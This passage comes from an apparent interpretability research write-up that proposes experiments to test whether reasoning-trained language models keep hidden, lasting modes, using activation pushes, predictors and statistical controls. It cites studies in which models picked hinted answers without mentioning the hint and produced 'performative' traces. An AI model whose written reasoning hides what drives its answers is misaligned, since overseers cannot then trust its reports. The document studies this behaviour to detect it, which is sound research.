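1. The first sees only features of the text, such as the words of recent sentences, the kinds of step they contain and the position in the trace.
2. The second also sees the base model's activations on that text.
3. The third sees everything the second does, plus the trained model's current regime.

Each would predict whether the trained model will switch between deriving and checking a few sentences later. Predicting the next token would be too easy, because the activation at the end of a sentence already contains the model's prediction of that token.

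In the opening example, the third predictor gains nothing because the chance of a switch is always 0.1, whatever the regime or the length of the run so far. Now suppose the trained model has a state of caution that doesn't show in its wording, and that the chance of a switch is 0.02 half the time and 0.18 the other half, depending on that state. The average is still 0.1, but knowing the state reduces the uncertainty about each switch from 0.47 bits to 0.41. Over 10,000 sentences, that adds up to about 580 bits, which is enough for a reliable test.

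The mode account predicts that the third predictor will outperform the second, even when predicting several sentences ahead. If it does not, that would count against the mode account, unless the second predictor was much larger or better trained. If the third predictor still does better after the trained model's estimated chance of success is added to the second, that would weaken the reweighting account.

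Existing studies show that activations can contain information that is not obvious from the written steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated at each step whether a model had already settled on its final answer, by converting activations at each layer into token probabilities and looking at the probability of the correct answer. It compared these estimates with the trace so far, found mismatches, and used matched pairs of models to study how reasoning training affects them. A model may stay settled on an answer for many sentences, so a regime study should check that its regimes reflect more than whether the model has settled on an answer.

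The text of a reasoning trace can also explain much of a model's behavior when the predictor uses it well. Macar and colleagues studied how the ethnicity and gender suggested by a job candidate's name affected whether Qwen3-8B decided to offer an interview. The presence or absence of certain kinds of sentence in the trace statistically accounted for 77.5% of the effect on average, though the analysis was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The remaining 22.5% need not have come from a hidden state, because the analysis sorted sentences into coarse groups and ignored much of their wording.

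A regime that predicts well would still need a causal test. Dalton trained linear classifiers to read the carry digits in addition problems from activations, and they worked about equally well before DPO and after RLVR. But pushing the activations along the directions the classifiers found did not change the carries correctly.

### One push with the text held fixed

The most direct test of a lasting mode is to perturb the model's activations once, hold the tokens fixed, and measure how long the effect persists.

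1. The model reads a trace by teacher forcing. At the end of one sentence, the experimenter adds a vector at a middle layer that moves the model towards another regime.
2. The model goes on reading the original text, with no further pushes.
3. At each later sentence, the experimenter compares the regime and the next-token distribution with those from a run without the push.

The later text is identical in both runs, so any remaining difference must come from stored activations. If the model wrote freely after the same intervention, the difference between runs would show the total effect, including the part caused by changes in the text.

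The persistence of a regime roughly predicts how long the effect of a push should last. With two regimes and the same chance p of staying in either, the influence of the starting regime shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 at each step. After five sentences, 33% of the initial effect would remain if p were 0.9, but only 1% if p were 0.7. The mode account therefore predicts that a push will last much longer in the trained model than in its base. If the effect faded equally fast in both, training would not have made the network better at holding a regime. The reweighting account would be hard to defend if the trained model kept favouring checks for several sentences after the push, in text that did not call for them.

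Holding the text fixed makes this test hard for a mode to pass, because the original words keep moving the model back towards its original regime. Passages made of sentences such as "So x = 4", which could lead to either a check or a new derivation, would make the test fairer. The experimenter could also have the pushed and unpushed models each read both their own text and the other's. A similar design separated the two routes in the earlier valence experiments.

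Text can carry a lasting influence without stored activations. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions and the 14B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which Harrasse and colleagues also studied. They added a hint to each question, such as a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first part of the trace, and generated 100 continuations. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the rise was usually gradual.

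The model never saw the hint in these runs, so the bias could only have come from the copied sentences. However, part of the gradual rise follows from the choice of traces. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without any hint. If an experimenter picks one of those traces and resamples from later and later points, the rate has to climb from 20% towards 100%. Comparing hinted traces with unhinted ones that reached the same answer would show how much the hint added. Macar and colleagues also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, so a single line in the prompt can produce what looks like a less careful mode.

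Before measuring how long a push lasts, researchers should confirm that it changes the current sentence in the intended way. Otherwise, the lack of a lasting effect is uninformative. For example, Dalton tried to change the carry in an addition problem by replacing the activations of eight tokens with those from another problem, but none of the 64 tests produced the complete answer that the new carry should have given. A method that learned which part of the activation to replace succeeded in 1.6% of cases before DPO and 12.5% after RLVR. These failures may mean that the carry is spread across the network, or that the experiment intervened in the wrong place.

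Researchers can also test how a push affects later sentences. With the text fixed, pushing the output of the last layer should have no effect on them. For a push at a middle layer, blocking attention to the pushed positions should remove the lasting effect. The comparison run needs the same block, since blocking also hides the words at those positions. Dalton used this kind of blocking on written solutions and found that hiding the step that used a carry disrupted the answer about as much as hiding a random passage. But hiding that step and the one before it disrupted the RLVR version more than hiding a random pair did. The model could apparently recover the carry from a neighbouring sentence, so blocking too little text can make a stored state look unimportant.

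### Checks that apply to every test

A smooth process with no regimes can produce the persistence values reported so far. Suppose z follows the single rule z(t+1) = 0.8 z(t) + random noise, and a two-regime fit divides it at zero. Neighbouring steps then fall on the same side with probability ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 0.80. If training only made z drift more slowly, so that 0.8 became 0.95, persistence would rise to about 0.90. Researchers should run the entire procedure on artificial traces generated by such a process, matched to the real ones in length and in correlation between neighbouring sentences. They should also run it on artificial traces with known regimes, to check that it recovers their true persistence.

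Researchers should fit both models with the same number of regimes and the same amount of text. Because one number of regimes may not suit both models, they could report persistence for every number from two to eight. They should measure the length of each stay in a regime in tokens as well as sentences.

The encoder and the switching model should be fitted and tested on different problems, and the layer should be chosen without using the test problems. Sentences from one trace resemble one another, so splitting sentences at random would test the encoder on text similar to what it was fitted on.

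Several random seeds are necessary because the fits vary. If persistence has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, a difference of 0.05 between two models is only about 1.6 standard errors with five seeds per model. Reaching two standard errors takes eight seeds per model, or 32 if the standard deviation is 0.10. The regimes should also be similar from one seed to the next. Venhoff and colleagues checked this for their sentence categories by retraining one autoencoder five times. On average, 93.3% of the categories in one run had a close match in another. Harrasse and colleagues report how much their measures vary between seeds, but two fits can have the same persistence and still divide the sentences differently.

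Tests that push a model's activations in a chosen direction need two controls that the transplant experiment lacked. The first is to apply pushes of equal size in random directions, at the same positions in both the base and the trained model. The second is to generate fresh answers without any push.
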